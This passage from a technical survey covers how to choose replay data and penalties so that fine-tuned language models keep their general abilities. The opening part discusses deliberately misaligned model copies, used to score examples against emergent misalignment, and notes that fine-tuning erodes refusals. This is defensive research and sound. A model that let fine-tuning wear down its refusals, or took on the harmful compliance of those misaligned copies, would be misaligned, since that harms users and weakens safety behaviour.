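The misaligned copies still give "Canberra" a probability of about 92%, only slightly below the reference model's 98%. Yet without $\varepsilon$, "Canberra" scores twelve times as high as the longer answer, because the denominator of its score is close to zero. In this example, the longer answer ranks first only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.28.

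Scores for short answers are also noisier. If the gap varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single-token answer. Short answers are therefore more likely to rank near the top by chance. A minimum answer length would be a simple safeguard, as would ranking by the plain difference in loss, which avoids the errors a denominator can introduce.

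Many of the examples with the largest gaps were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with harmful requests that an aligned model would refuse. Models trained on examples selected this way gave more incoherent answers to general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues removed any candidate with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among the first ten words of its answer.

This filter is crude, as they acknowledge, and would also remove a reply that began by saying sorry for someone's loss. But it made a large difference with the bigger of their two models, which has 32 billion parameters. There, the unfiltered selection protected against emergent misalignment less well than random examples on three of the four datasets, while the filtered one was better than random on two and slightly worse on two. (The section on KL penalties compares these results with other defences.)

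The filter removes examples of refusal, a behaviour that fine-tuning often damages. As the first section described, even harmless training data weakened refusals in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Someone who uses this score should therefore decide separately how many refusals to include, and pair them with requests that should be refused.

### From one token to the whole distribution

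The perplexity gap depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a drifted copy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the text continues with the first token, the copy's loss is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$. If it continues with the second, the copy's loss is lower by $\ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56$, so the example appears to need no protection, even though the model has changed by the same amount in both cases.

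KL divergence removes this dependence on chance by averaging over both words with the reference model's own probabilities:

$$0.6 \times 0.69 - 0.4 \times 0.56 = 0.19.$$

The KL divergence between the two models is never negative, and it is zero only if their predictions are identical. If the reference model wrote the text, the gap between the models' losses equals the KL divergence on average, which is also why self-generated data act like a KL penalty. If the text comes from another source, the gap can differ from the KL divergence, and it then partly measures which model's style is closer to the text's.

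### A trial run on the target data

*NADS* (Zhang, Wu and Du, 2026) uses KL divergence and a different drifted copy. The researchers first fine-tune the model on the target data with the settings planned for the real run, but with nothing to limit drift. They use this trial model, which they call a "navigator", to measure how the planned training changes predictions on other data. They evaluate it every 500 steps and keep the version with the lowest loss on 1,000 held-out target examples.

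Both models then read every candidate. At position $t$, let $\pi_t$ be the reference model's distribution over the next token and $p_t$ the trial model's. The score for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,p_t)\;e^{-\gamma H(\pi_t)}, \qquad \gamma = 0.7.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the reference model's next-token prediction is. When one token has all the probability, the exponential factor is 1 and the divergence counts in full. When 20 tokens are equally likely, $H = \ln 20 \approx 3$ and the factor is about 0.12. Zhang and colleagues added this factor because a change in an uncertain prediction may be noise. However, it also gives little weight to places where many continuations are reasonable, as in storytelling, so the score detects drift in style poorly.

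Ranking by $u$ alone can select thousands of near-duplicates, since similar texts drift by similar amounts. The method therefore represents each candidate by a vector $z_i$, the average of the reference model's last-layer internal states over the text, and looks for the set $S$ of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i + \beta \log\det\Big(I + \sum_{i \in S} z_i z_i^{\top}\Big).$$

The determinant is larger when the vectors point in different directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is 3 if they are identical and 4 if they are at right angles. With $\beta = 1$, the second pair gains $\ln 4 - \ln 3 \approx 0.29$, so a duplicate is chosen over a candidate at right angles only if its $u$ is more than 0.29 higher.

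Maximising this exactly over 300,000 candidates would take far too long. Zhang and colleagues compress each vector to 256 numbers, rescale them to remove most of the correlation between them, and ignore the rest. This reduces the determinant to a simple product. They then select the final set through 50 rounds of adjusting weights and keeping the largest ones. On that set, the simplified diversity term differed from the full one by 2.4%.

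The final run trains on all the target data and adds a KL penalty towards the reference model, computed on the selected texts with a weight of 5.

### How much better than random choice?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 110,000 programming examples. Each replay method could use 5% of a candidate pool of 300,000 synthetic requests and answers written by a larger Qwen model. Each cell in the table gives the average score on four general benchmarks (common sense, science, broad knowledge and school mathematics), then the score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems that measures the target skill. Mix-cd is an older replay method described below.

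| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.0 / 28.2 | 47.2 / 35.8 | 63.1 / 61.1 |
| Target data only | 37.5 / 45.1 | 40.3 / 58.2 | 57.5 / 75.8 |
| Random examples | 37.8 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 54.1 | 57.7 / 72.5 |
| Mix-cd | 41.4 / 42.6 | 45.4 / 55.9 | 60.8 / 71.4 |
| NADS | 42.5 / 44.4 | 46.4 / 57.9 | 62.2 / 74.5 |

NADS prevented between 84% and 92% of the loss in general ability, with little reduction in the programming gain. The contrast was even larger on HumanEval, a programming test, when the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on mathematics. Its score fell from 28.2 to 15.3 after plain fine-tuning and to 17.4 with random examples, but stayed at 28.2 with NADS.

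The random examples in the table had no KL penalty, so some of the advantage could come from the penalty instead of the selection. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama by applying the same penalty to 15,000 examples chosen in different ways. The general average was 38.0 with random examples, 38.8 with examples ranked by perplexity, 38.0 with examples chosen only for diversity, and 42.5 with NADS. Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered most:

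| Selection, with the same penalty | General average | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full NADS | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| Without the entropy gate | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| Without the diversity term | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Without the KL divergence | 37.6 | 42.3 |

In another test, they divided the candidates by score and chose a diverse set from one band at a time. The top fifth gave a general average of 41.8, the middle fifth 39.4 and the bottom fifth 37.8. The score therefore identifies more protective examples, at least for these benchmarks. Using 3,000 examples chosen by NADS gave an average of 39.3, which was higher than the average with 15,000 random examples. Increasing the number of examples from 15,000 to 30,000 added only 0.1 points, and with 45,000 both averages fell slightly.

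The poor results from random examples weaken this evidence. Random examples made up about 12% of the training examples, yet with the KL penalty they recovered only half a point of the 5.5 points that Llama had lost. Unselected general data prevented far more forgetting in the experiments by Bethune and colleagues and by Marek and colleagues, described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to noise and redundancy in the synthetic pool. Redundancy is plausible, but noise in the answers should do little harm under a KL penalty, which does not train the model to give those answers. Adding random examples under the penalty also reduced the general average by 0.7 to 1.1 points in models trained on a selected tenth of the target data. This is even harder to explain, because the penalty is lowest when the model matches the reference model. Selection may help much less where random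 replay works normally, which is a reason to test random replay on one's own task before computing selection scores.

### Predicting which examples the model will forget

Scores from the trial model can be wrong for the final model, because the final model trains with a penalty that the trial model did not have. Zhang and colleagues report that candidates with high scores also show large increases in loss, but they measured those increases in the trial model, so this mostly compares two measures of the same change. A better test is whether scores from the final model would rank the candidates the same way. At the penalty weight they used, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.94, and 78% of the top-scoring candidates were the same. Agreement fell when they raised the penalty weight to 50.

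Rankings also depend on when the trial run stops. The rankings from an early checkpoint and the chosen one had a rank correlation of 0.67 and shared only 56% of their top candidates. The early model had barely drifted, so its scores contained little information, while a much later one had drifted further than the real run would. In five other combinations of model and target data, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out target loss always gave the best overall result, usually by about one point in general ability. Corrupting 40% of the held-out answers led to a worse choice of checkpoint and lowered Llama's score by 1.6 points.

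Mix-cd, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, selects examples only after the model has forgotten them. It replays "collateral damage", meaning examples that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. This criterion is easy to interpret and counts a change only if it affects the answer. But it needs questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and it misses an example whose correct answer has become much less likely but is still the model's first choice.

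The simpler signal may still be nearly as good. Across the three models in the first table, Mix-cd's gain in general ability over random examples was 68% to 83% of NADS's gain. Mix-cd did not use the KL penalty and was not included in the controlled comparison, so replaying forgotten examples with the same penalty might match NADS. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented Mix-cd for these results because its original code was not available.

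### Adapting the schedule to each example

Another family of methods borrows from spaced repetition, the study technique in which learners review a flashcard soon after getting it wrong and less often once they know it. *MSSR* applies the idea to a model that learns several tasks in turn and keeps stored examples of the earlier ones. The method gives every stored example a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and shrinks at each training step:

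$$m_{t+1} = m_t\,e^{-h}, \qquad h = \frac{a + b\,\phi(\ell)}{S}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the example's recent loss, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ is an S-shaped function that separates low losses from high ones. $S$ is the example's stability, which ranges from 1 to 10. The default constants are $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$. Replaying an example resets its strength to 1 and raises its stability, so its strength then fades more slowly.

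If an easy example has a rescaled loss of 0.1 and a hard one has 0.9, both with a stability of 1, their decay rates are about 0.014 and 0.206. The easy example therefore takes 51 steps to fall to half strength, and the hard one takes 3.4. After ten steps, their strengths are 0.87 and 0.13. The chance of replay is proportional to an inverse power of strength. If that power is 1, the hard example is now about seven times as likely to be replayed.

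A second rule sets when to replay and how much. The gaps between replays widen, for instance from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15, and the share of replayed examples falls towards a fixed minimum. In one comparison, a constant gap of 3 gave an average accuracy of 76.1% and a 4.8% drop from forgetting, while the rule's widening gaps gave 78.5% and 2.4%. A simpler sequence of 1, 3, 7 and 15 gave 77.8% and 3.1%, so most of the benefit came from replaying often at first and less often later.

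After training on eleven tasks in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B had 62.2% accuracy on the first (classifying news) without replay, 76.4% with fixed replay and 78.1% with the full adaptive method. Fixed replay alone provided most of the protection on that task. The adaptive method made a larger difference on ARC, a test of science questions, where the results were 38.5%, 43.2% and 56.9% in the same order.

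These estimates take little extra compute because they reuse losses from training, but they are crude. An example that the reference model always predicted badly keeps a high loss and looks fragile, even if fine-tuning has not affected it. Strength also decays at a rate that does not depend on the new task, so a skill unrelated to that task appears to fade just as a conflicting one does. Because the method makes no extra passes over the stored data, an example that has not been sampled recently keeps an old loss.

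The method suits a limited store of valuable examples, such as hand-written instructions, that a developer will replay through several rounds of training. In a single fine-tuning run with fresh web text, no passage repeats, so there are no repeats to schedule. A developer could improve the method with little extra compute by storing the reference model's loss on each example once and using the increase over that loss instead of the raw loss.

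### What the scores cost

A forward pass runs an example through a model to get its predictions. A training step also computes gradients and updates the weights. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that training on an example takes about nine times as much computing time as a forward pass.

| Method | Extra training | Forward passes per candidate | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gap with three copies | Three runs on harmful data | 4 | Any later target task for the same model |
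| NADS | One run on the target data | 2 | Only the same target data and settings |
| Replaying forgotten examples | A model that has already been through fine-tuning | At least 2 | Same as NADS |
| MSSR | None | None | Updates during training |

For a company with many customers, selecting examples by perplexity gap adds very little compute per run. With 10,000 candidates, three misaligned copies of the model and 100 fine-tuning runs of 6,000 examples each, scoring takes 40,000 forward passes and fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 5.4 million, so scoring adds about 0.7%. Kaczér and colleagues don't count training the misaligned copies, which adds another 3% if each takes as much compute as a customer's run. For one person with one target set, scoring the candidates and training the copies would together take nearly four times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

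NADS roughly doubles the computing time of a run. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the trial run took 15.8 GPU-hours, scoring took 5.2, choosing the set took 0.02 and the final run took 23.8. The total was 44.8 GPU-hours, whereas ordinary replay without a selection step would need about 23. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, the total was 113 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues did not give the competing methods this extra time, which could have been used to try more mixing fractions or penalty weights.

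There are three ways to lower this cost:

- **Use a run that already exists.** The sweep described in the previous section includes a run with $p = 0$. That is a trial model in Zhang and colleagues' sense, provided that it used the same settings as the final run, so only the scoring remains.
- **Train the trial model with a low-rank update.** On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, this took 74% of the time and 16% of the memory. It picked 82% of the same top candidates, and the final general average was 42.4 instead of 42.5.
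- **Score only part of the pool.** With 3,000 target examples and three passes over them, fine-tuning costs the equivalent of 81,000 forward passes. Scoring 300,000 candidates with two models takes 600,000, about seven times as much. Drawing 15,000 candidates at random and scoring those takes 30,000.

### Drift that the trial models do not show

Every score of this kind measures only the changes that its trial models undergo, on the texts in its pool. The misaligned copies in Kaczér and colleagues' method show which good answers become unlikely as a model turns harmful, but they give no particular information about whether a customer's data will damage the model's French. The trial model in NADS is trained on the target data itself, so it is the better guide to ordinary forgetting, but it cannot show damage to refusals if the pool contains no harmful requests. The general benchmarks in the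 NADS paper all test knowledge, reasoning or programming, so they would not have shown such damage either.

Both scores also measure predictions on text the model didn't write. A model may predict a good answer almost as well as before but start its own answer differently and go on to give a different response. Averaging over a long answer understates the effect of early tokens. If the first word decides whether the model refuses and fine-tuning changes only that prediction, averaging over a 200-token answer divides the change by 200. Scoring the first few tokens separately would catch such cases.

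The final model is trained to keep its predictions on the selected examples, so it may fit the target data through changes that affect other examples more. In a small case from the second section, replaying one kind of input protected that kind but increased the error on another. One can check for this by scoring a fresh random sample with the final model. If new examples now have high scores, they can be added to the mix, though this requires another training run.

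The simplest precaution is to select only part of the general data by score, perhaps half, and draw the rest at random from a broad pool. The random portion also covers behaviour that did not change in any trial model. Estimating average drift still requires a separate random sample or importance weights.

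## Selecting by similarity, gradients and coverage

Drawing general data at random takes almost no compute, so a selection method has to beat a random sample by enough to justify the compute it uses for scoring. That is hard to do, since Bethune and colleagues drew their general text at random and found that 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting.

### Random and stratified samples

A random sample from a broad pool is unbiased but has high variance for rare topics. If 0.5% of the pool is legal text, 2,000 random passages include about ten legal ones. A sample of 200 includes one on average, and 37% of such samples include none.

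*Stratified sampling* reduces this variance. One divides the pool into categories, such as web pages, code and dialogue, and draws a set number of examples from each. Suppose that 90% of a pool is web text and 10% is code, and that fine-tuning raises the loss by 0.1 on average on web text and by 1.1 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each category. The variance of a single random example is then

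$$\underbrace{0.2^2}_{\text{within categories}} + \underbrace{0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1.1 - 0.1)^2}_{\text{between categories}} = 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.$$

Taking exactly nine web passages for every passage of code removes the 0.09, so the stratified sample represents the pool as well as a random sample about three times its size. This gain disappears if both categories drift equally. One can also deliberately bias the mix towards an important category, such as refusals, by taking extra examples from it.

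*Replay on Demand* tests whether choosing the most forgotten passages works better than choosing at random. The method scores each general passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each target passage by how far its loss exceeds that of a specialist model trained only on the target data. The highest-scoring passages from both pools fill each batch, so the method needs no preset mixing fraction. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on German this way, the kinds of web text most vulnerable to forgetting appeared up to 2.1 times as often as in the general pool, and mathematics textbooks appeared less often.

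When the share of general data was fixed, choosing general passages by score gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as choosing them at random. The improvement came from letting general and target passages compete for selection, so that the share of general data could vary. On legal text, this reached the same target loss as a run with 10% random general data, but general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. The amount of general data used at each point in training seems to have mattered more than the choice of passages.

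In the competition, the first batches contained almost no general data and the last ones contained 19–32%, contrary to the usual advice to protect the model from the start. These runs used billions of tokens, which left time for later batches to repair early damage. A short fine-tuning run may not leave enough time for this. The method also requires a full extra run to train the specialist, although a 4-billion-parameter specialist worked for a 9-billion-parameter model.

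Random selection is also hard to beat for choosing instruction data, a related problem that researchers have studied more. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compares methods that each picked 10,000 examples from large, varied pools. None was significantly better than five random draws, and a few did worse than the worst draw. However, the significance test compared scores across different benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a small, consistent gain. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that no method stayed competitive across datasets, budgets and benchmarks, and that selection often cost more than fine-tuning on all the data.

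A random sample is therefore enough when the pool is broad, the sample has thousands of passages, and no rare behaviour needs protection. If one does, stratifying the sample is the improvement that takes the least extra work. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), many methods did worse than random selection when choosing from pools of millions of examples, but a method based on similarity between texts did better, even with total computation held equal.

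### Measuring similarity to the target data

The simplest similarity method represents each text by a vector, called an embedding, as NADS does. It then ranks candidates by how close their vectors are to those of the target examples. Computing the embeddings takes one forward pass per text.

*Importance resampling* can work without a neural network. It uses counts of words and short phrases to estimate how probable a document is in the target text and in the pool. It then samples documents in proportion to the ratio of the first probability to the second. If "plaintiff" is 20 times as common in the target text as in the pool, each occurrence multiplies a document's weight by about 20. A few long documents can therefore receive enormous weights.

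*Optimal transport* compares whole datasets. It finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution, $P$, into another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{z,z'} C(z,z')\,\pi(z,z').$$

Here $\pi(z,z')$ is the amount of probability moved from $z$ to $z'$, and $C(z,z')$ is the penalty for moving one unit, usually the distance between their embeddings. Summing $\pi$ over $z'$ must give $P$, and summing it over $z$ must give $Q$. A plain ranking might pick a thousand passages that all resemble the same target example. Optimal transport discourages this because each target example can receive only its own share of the probability.

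Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*, used optimal transport to select general data for image classifiers. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, on eight smaller datasets of subjects such as birds, cars and textures. Each run also trained on images from 100 ImageNet classes. They relaxed the transport problem so that it had to cover every target class but could leave ImageNet classes unused.

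For a model pretrained without labels, average accuracy was 81.8% with no ImageNet images, 82.8% with random classes and 84.8% with selected ones. The gain was larger with fewer target images, as expected if general data mainly reduce variance. The researchers also divided ImageNet into ten groups by similarity to the target, and adding the least similar groups gave lower accuracy than plain fine-tuning. But they measured accuracy only on the target tasks, so the experiment does not show which images would best have prevented forgetting.

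### Allowing for what the model already knows

Kang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Get more for less*, point out that matching the target wastes examples on things the model already knows. Imagine a model pretrained on 99% cats and 1% dogs, with a target task that is half cats and half dogs. After light fine-tuning, the model behaves as if it had trained on a weighted mixture of old and new data, say 90% old and 10% new. If the new data match the target, dogs make up

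$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$$

of that mixture. If the new data are all dogs, the share is 10.9%, so each example does about twice as much to close the gap.

GOT-D selects examples using the gradient of the optimal transport distance between the candidate pool and the target data. It computes how this distance would change if each candidate became slightly more common in the pool, and picks the candidates that would reduce it fastest. The pool stands in for the pretraining data, so the two must be similar. The model trains on the selected text before the target data, so this is a preparatory stage rather than mixing.

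On eight text-classification tasks, the average score of BERT, an older language model, was 82.7 without the extra stage, 82.8 with random text, 83.0 with importance resampling and 83.8 with GOT-D. The gain from GOT-D is about as large as the spread between repeated runs. The method had a much larger effect on toxic language. Kang and colleagues gave it 2,500 inoffensive passages as the target and had it choose 20,000 passages of web text for training GPT-2, a small early model:

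| Training text | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 tries, after a toxic prompt | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34.2 | 42.2% |
| Random | 58% | 29.4 | 42.9% |
| GOT-D | 28% | 33.8 | 40.8% |

Both sets were the same size and came from the same pool. The selected text changed the target behaviour far more, while the random text helped more with general prediction (measured by perplexity, where lower is better) and slightly more with the other tasks.

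Later work refined how similarity is measured. *TSDS* (2024) describes an optimal transport method that corrects for near-duplicates and lets the user balance closeness to the target against diversity. The paper warns that selection can exaggerate biases in the target examples. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) show that several selection algorithms approximately minimise a distance to the target. When they represented each text by its gradient, this distance strongly predicted the trained model's performance, so the representation may matter as much as the algorithm.

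### Near and far general data

General data close to the target can improve the target task by reducing variance while adding little bias. They are less useful against drift, since the target data already train similar skills. Methods for training a model on a series of tasks often replay the old tasks that differ most from the new one. *InsCL* (2024) measures the optimal transport distance between the instructions of each old task and those of the new one, and replays more data from the more distant tasks. *Dynosaur* (2023) also replayed the tasks least like the new ones. Comparing tasks by their instructions instead of their example data raised scores on unseen tasks by 0.6 points at the second training stage and 2.0 at the third.

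Closeness is not always best for the target task either, as Kotha and Liang's web-navigation experiment showed.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to which abilities are at risk. Suppose that a step of size $\eta$ follows the target gradient $g_{\text{target}}$. The loss on a general example with gradient $g_i$ then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_i^{\top} g_{\text{target}}.$$

A fine-tuning step lowers the loss on a general example if the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the general loss point the same way, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and hardly changes it if they are at right angles. Training on Python exercises may not affect a model's French poetry, which is very different, but may worsen its work in a similar programming language because the syntax differs. Comparing gradients can detect such conflicts, and some replay methods do this. *LLM Evolution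 as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of continual learning, cites a method called HESIT that selects replay examples by their gradient influence.

### Fisher information

The average gradient on general text starts close to zero, so the rise in average general loss comes mostly from curvature. *Fisher information* is a way to estimate this. For weight $i$, it is the average squared gradient over $M$ general texts:

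$$\Lambda_i = \frac{g_{1,i}^2 + g_{2,i}^2 + \dots + g_{M,i}^2}{M}.$$

Here $g_{j,i}$ is the derivative of the loss on text $j$ with respect to weight $i$. A high $\Lambda_i$ means that small changes to the weight noticeably alter the model's predictions on general text. If fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount $\Delta_i$, general loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Lambda_i \Delta_i^2$. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 for a weight with $\Lambda = 4$, but by only 0.00005 for a weight with $\Lambda = 0.01$, so storing new knowledge in the second weight would be safer.

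*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to choose which target documents to train on. The method is an alternative to adding general data, because it trains only on target documents and uses general text only to estimate $\Lambda$.

For each target document with gradient $g$, they compute two vectors, weight by weight:

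$$a = \sqrt{\Lambda}\,g \quad\text{(anchor)}, \qquad f = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\Lambda}} \quad\text{(frontier)}.$$

The anchor vector emphasises weights that general predictions depend on, and the frontier vector emphasises those that can change freely. With the two weights above and $g = (1, 1)$, the anchor vector is $(2, 0.1)$ and the frontier vector is $(0.5, 10)$. The method then looks for the set $S$ of documents that maximises

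$$\log\det\Big(I + \beta\sum_{x \in S} a_x a_x^{\top}\Big) + \alpha\,\log\det\Big(I + \gamma\sum_{x \in S} f_x f_x^{\top}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. As in NADS, the log-determinant rewards variety. It also grows with the length of the vectors.

The aim is to find documents that disturb the model less, but the objective favours long anchor vectors, which belong to documents that would strongly change sensitive weights. It also gives the same value for $a$ and $-a$, so it cannot distinguish a document that reinforces an old ability from one that damages it. Zhao and colleagues describe the anchor term as favouring documents that fit what the model already knows, but nothing in the formula ensures this. The term does work in their tests, though it is unclear why. Removing it raised forgetting from 0.4 to 5.0 points, and removing the frontier term cut the medical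 gain from 5.5 to 0.8.

### One billion selected tokens against ten billion with replay

Zhao and colleagues trained TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of medical text, and Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion. Each cell shows the average gain on medical questions, then the average loss on five general benchmarks, both in points:

| Training data | TinyLlama | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
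| Random medical text | +0.2 / 3.5 | +0.5 / 2.5 |
| Medical text chosen by importance resampling | +2.4 / 2.9 | not tested |
| Medical text with replay | −2.6 / 0.9 | −1.8 / 0.6 |
| Medical text chosen with Fisher information | +5.5 / 0.4 | +4.4 / 0.1 |

With only 1 billion selected tokens, TinyLlama gained 3.0 points on medicine and lost 0.6 on general tests. With replay and 10 billion tokens, it lost 2.0 points on medicine and 0.8 on the general tests. The longer run used ten times as many tokens but took only 3.9 times as many GPU-hours (271 compared with 69, including selection), because the selection method has to process many documents that it then rejects.

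Raising the share of replay in TinyLlama's training from 0 to 50% steadily reduced forgetting but also reduced the medical gain, and no share did as well as the selected text on both measures. Training loss was a poor guide to these results. Final loss fell from about 2.10 without replay to 1.68 with 30% and 1.47 with 50%, because familiar text is easier to predict. The Fisher-guided run ended near 1.80.

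The replay runs are a weak baseline because they left both models worse at medicine than before training. Replay displaced medical text because the total number of tokens was fixed, but that cannot fully explain the decline. The 10-billion-token run with 30% replay included 7 billion medical tokens, yet it did worse on medicine than a run with 4 billion random medical tokens and no replay. The comparison with the Fisher-guided runs also changes two things at once, because the replay runs both added general data and used unselected medical text. Zhao and colleagues do not report a run that combined selected medical text with a little replay, which might do better than either method alone.

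Some individual scores also changed by more than the average loss of 0.4 points. TinyLlama lost 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and gained 2.7 on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

All of these results come from training two models on medical text with low-rank updates, and none of the experiments tested refusals or honesty. The method also needs far more target text than the model will train on. Zhao and colleagues chose from a pool of about 45 billion medical tokens, whereas someone with 3,000 hand-written examples usually needs all of them.

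### Effects on later training

A data selection method can improve performance on the current task but make the next one harder to learn. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compares methods on a model of about 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned in turn on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each method selected a quarter of the available training data at each stage. In the table, learning speed is the area under the early learning curve on the next task, so higher is better.

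| Selection method | Current task | Speed on next task | Forgetting | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 49.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 43.2 |
| Largest gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Highest quality score | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 44.9 |
| Most diverse | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 50.6 |
| Long-horizon method | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 53.1 |

Choosing the examples with the largest gradients gave the best score on the current task and the worst results on everything else. These examples tended to push the model in the same direction. The strongest direction accounted for 63% of the variation in their gradients, compared with 31% for random examples and 27% for diverse ones. Yang and colleagues' long-horizon method adds rewards for covering neglected skills and for helping on a small sample of possible future tasks, and penalises repeated selection of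 similar examples.

The exact numbers are weak evidence because the paper does not name the base model or specify which of several possible datasets it used, and it calls its task sequences "stylized". The ranking is still plausible and fits the earlier evidence that general data should be varied. But it concerns the selection of target data, so it does not show that choosing general data by gradient would have the same effect. Yang and colleagues found the problem most severe when the next task had little in common with the current one, and someone who will fine-tune a model only once can mostly ignore it.

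### The methods compared

"Bias" in this table means a systematic difference between the selected examples and the pool they came from, which may be intentional.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A broad pool | Almost none | None | High for rare topics in small samples |
| Stratified sampling | Category labels | Very low | None if proportional; otherwise towards chosen categories | Lower, if categories drift differently |
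| Embedding similarity | Target examples and an embedding model | One forward pass per text | Towards the target; omits distant skills | Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size |
| Importance resampling | Target text and word counts | Very low | Towards the target's vocabulary | High if a few documents have very large weights |
| Optimal transport | Embeddings of the pool and target | Embedding, then minutes of GPU time for millions of texts | Towards the target, or towards what the model lacks (GOT-D) | Depends on how well a few target examples represent the task |
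| Change in predictions (perplexity gap, NADS) | One or more drifted models | Extra training runs and two or more passes per text | Towards the kinds of drift in those models | High for short answers |
| *Replay on Demand* | A specialist model and a representative general pool | An extra training run, plus scoring at every step | Towards text whose loss has risen | Scores change during training |
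| Fisher-guided selection (of target data) | A large target pool and a general sample | A gradient for most candidates; 42% of GPU time in the 4-billion-token test | Towards varied documents with large gradients | Unstable where Fisher values are near zero, unless one sets a minimum |
| Largest loss or gradient | The current model | A forward pass or a gradient per text | Towards hard and unusual examples | Sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples |

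## Weight decay, distance penalties and low-rank updates compared with mixing

Weight decay, penalties on distance from the pretrained weights and low-rank updates all limit how the weights can change. They need no general data, which is useful because every source of it has some drawback. But the aim is to limit changes in behaviour, and weight changes of the same size can cause very different amounts of drift.

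### Three penalties on the weights

In the table, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^0$ is its pretrained value and $\mu$ is the penalty strength. The Fisher information $\Lambda_i$ from the previous section estimates how sensitive the model's general predictions are to that weight.

| Method | Term added to the target loss | Pulls each weight towards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ | Zero |
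| Distance penalty | $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$ | Its pretrained value |
| Elastic weight consolidation | $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i \Lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$ | Its pretrained value, more strongly if general predictions depend on it |

Suppose fine-tuning has lowered a weight from 0.5 to 0.4. The distance penalty pulls it back towards 0.5, while weight decay pulls it further away, towards zero. Weight decay is also very weak at the learning rates common in fine-tuning. At each step, AdamW, the usual optimiser, shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps of decay shrink the weights by only 0.1%.

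Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017, before large language models. Its connection to mixing follows from the curvature argument in the previous section, which Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also use to analyse forgetting. A small update $\Delta$ raises the general loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Mixing adds the general loss itself to the objective, so for small updates it penalises exactly this quantity. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of $H$, estimated by Fisher information. The distance penalty goes further and treats every weight as equally sensitive.

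### Equal movement, unequal drift

If changing a model's two weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ raises its general loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(9\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2)$, then moving only the first weight by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.18, and moving only the second by 0.2 raises it by 0.02. The distance penalty is the same in both cases.

Suppose the target task only requires the sum of the two weights to rise by 0.2. Among the updates that achieve this, the distance penalty is smallest when each weight rises by 0.1, which raises general loss by 0.05. The elastic weight consolidation penalty is smallest when the first weight rises by 0.02 and the second by 0.18. This update moves the weights a greater distance overall but raises general loss by only 0.018.

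Elastic weight consolidation fails when weights interact. If general predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, the rise in general loss might be $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2$. Raising both weights by 0.1 then increases the loss by 0.18, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Each weight has $\Lambda = 9$, so elastic weight consolidation penalises both updates equally. Mixing can distinguish them because it runs the changed model on general text.

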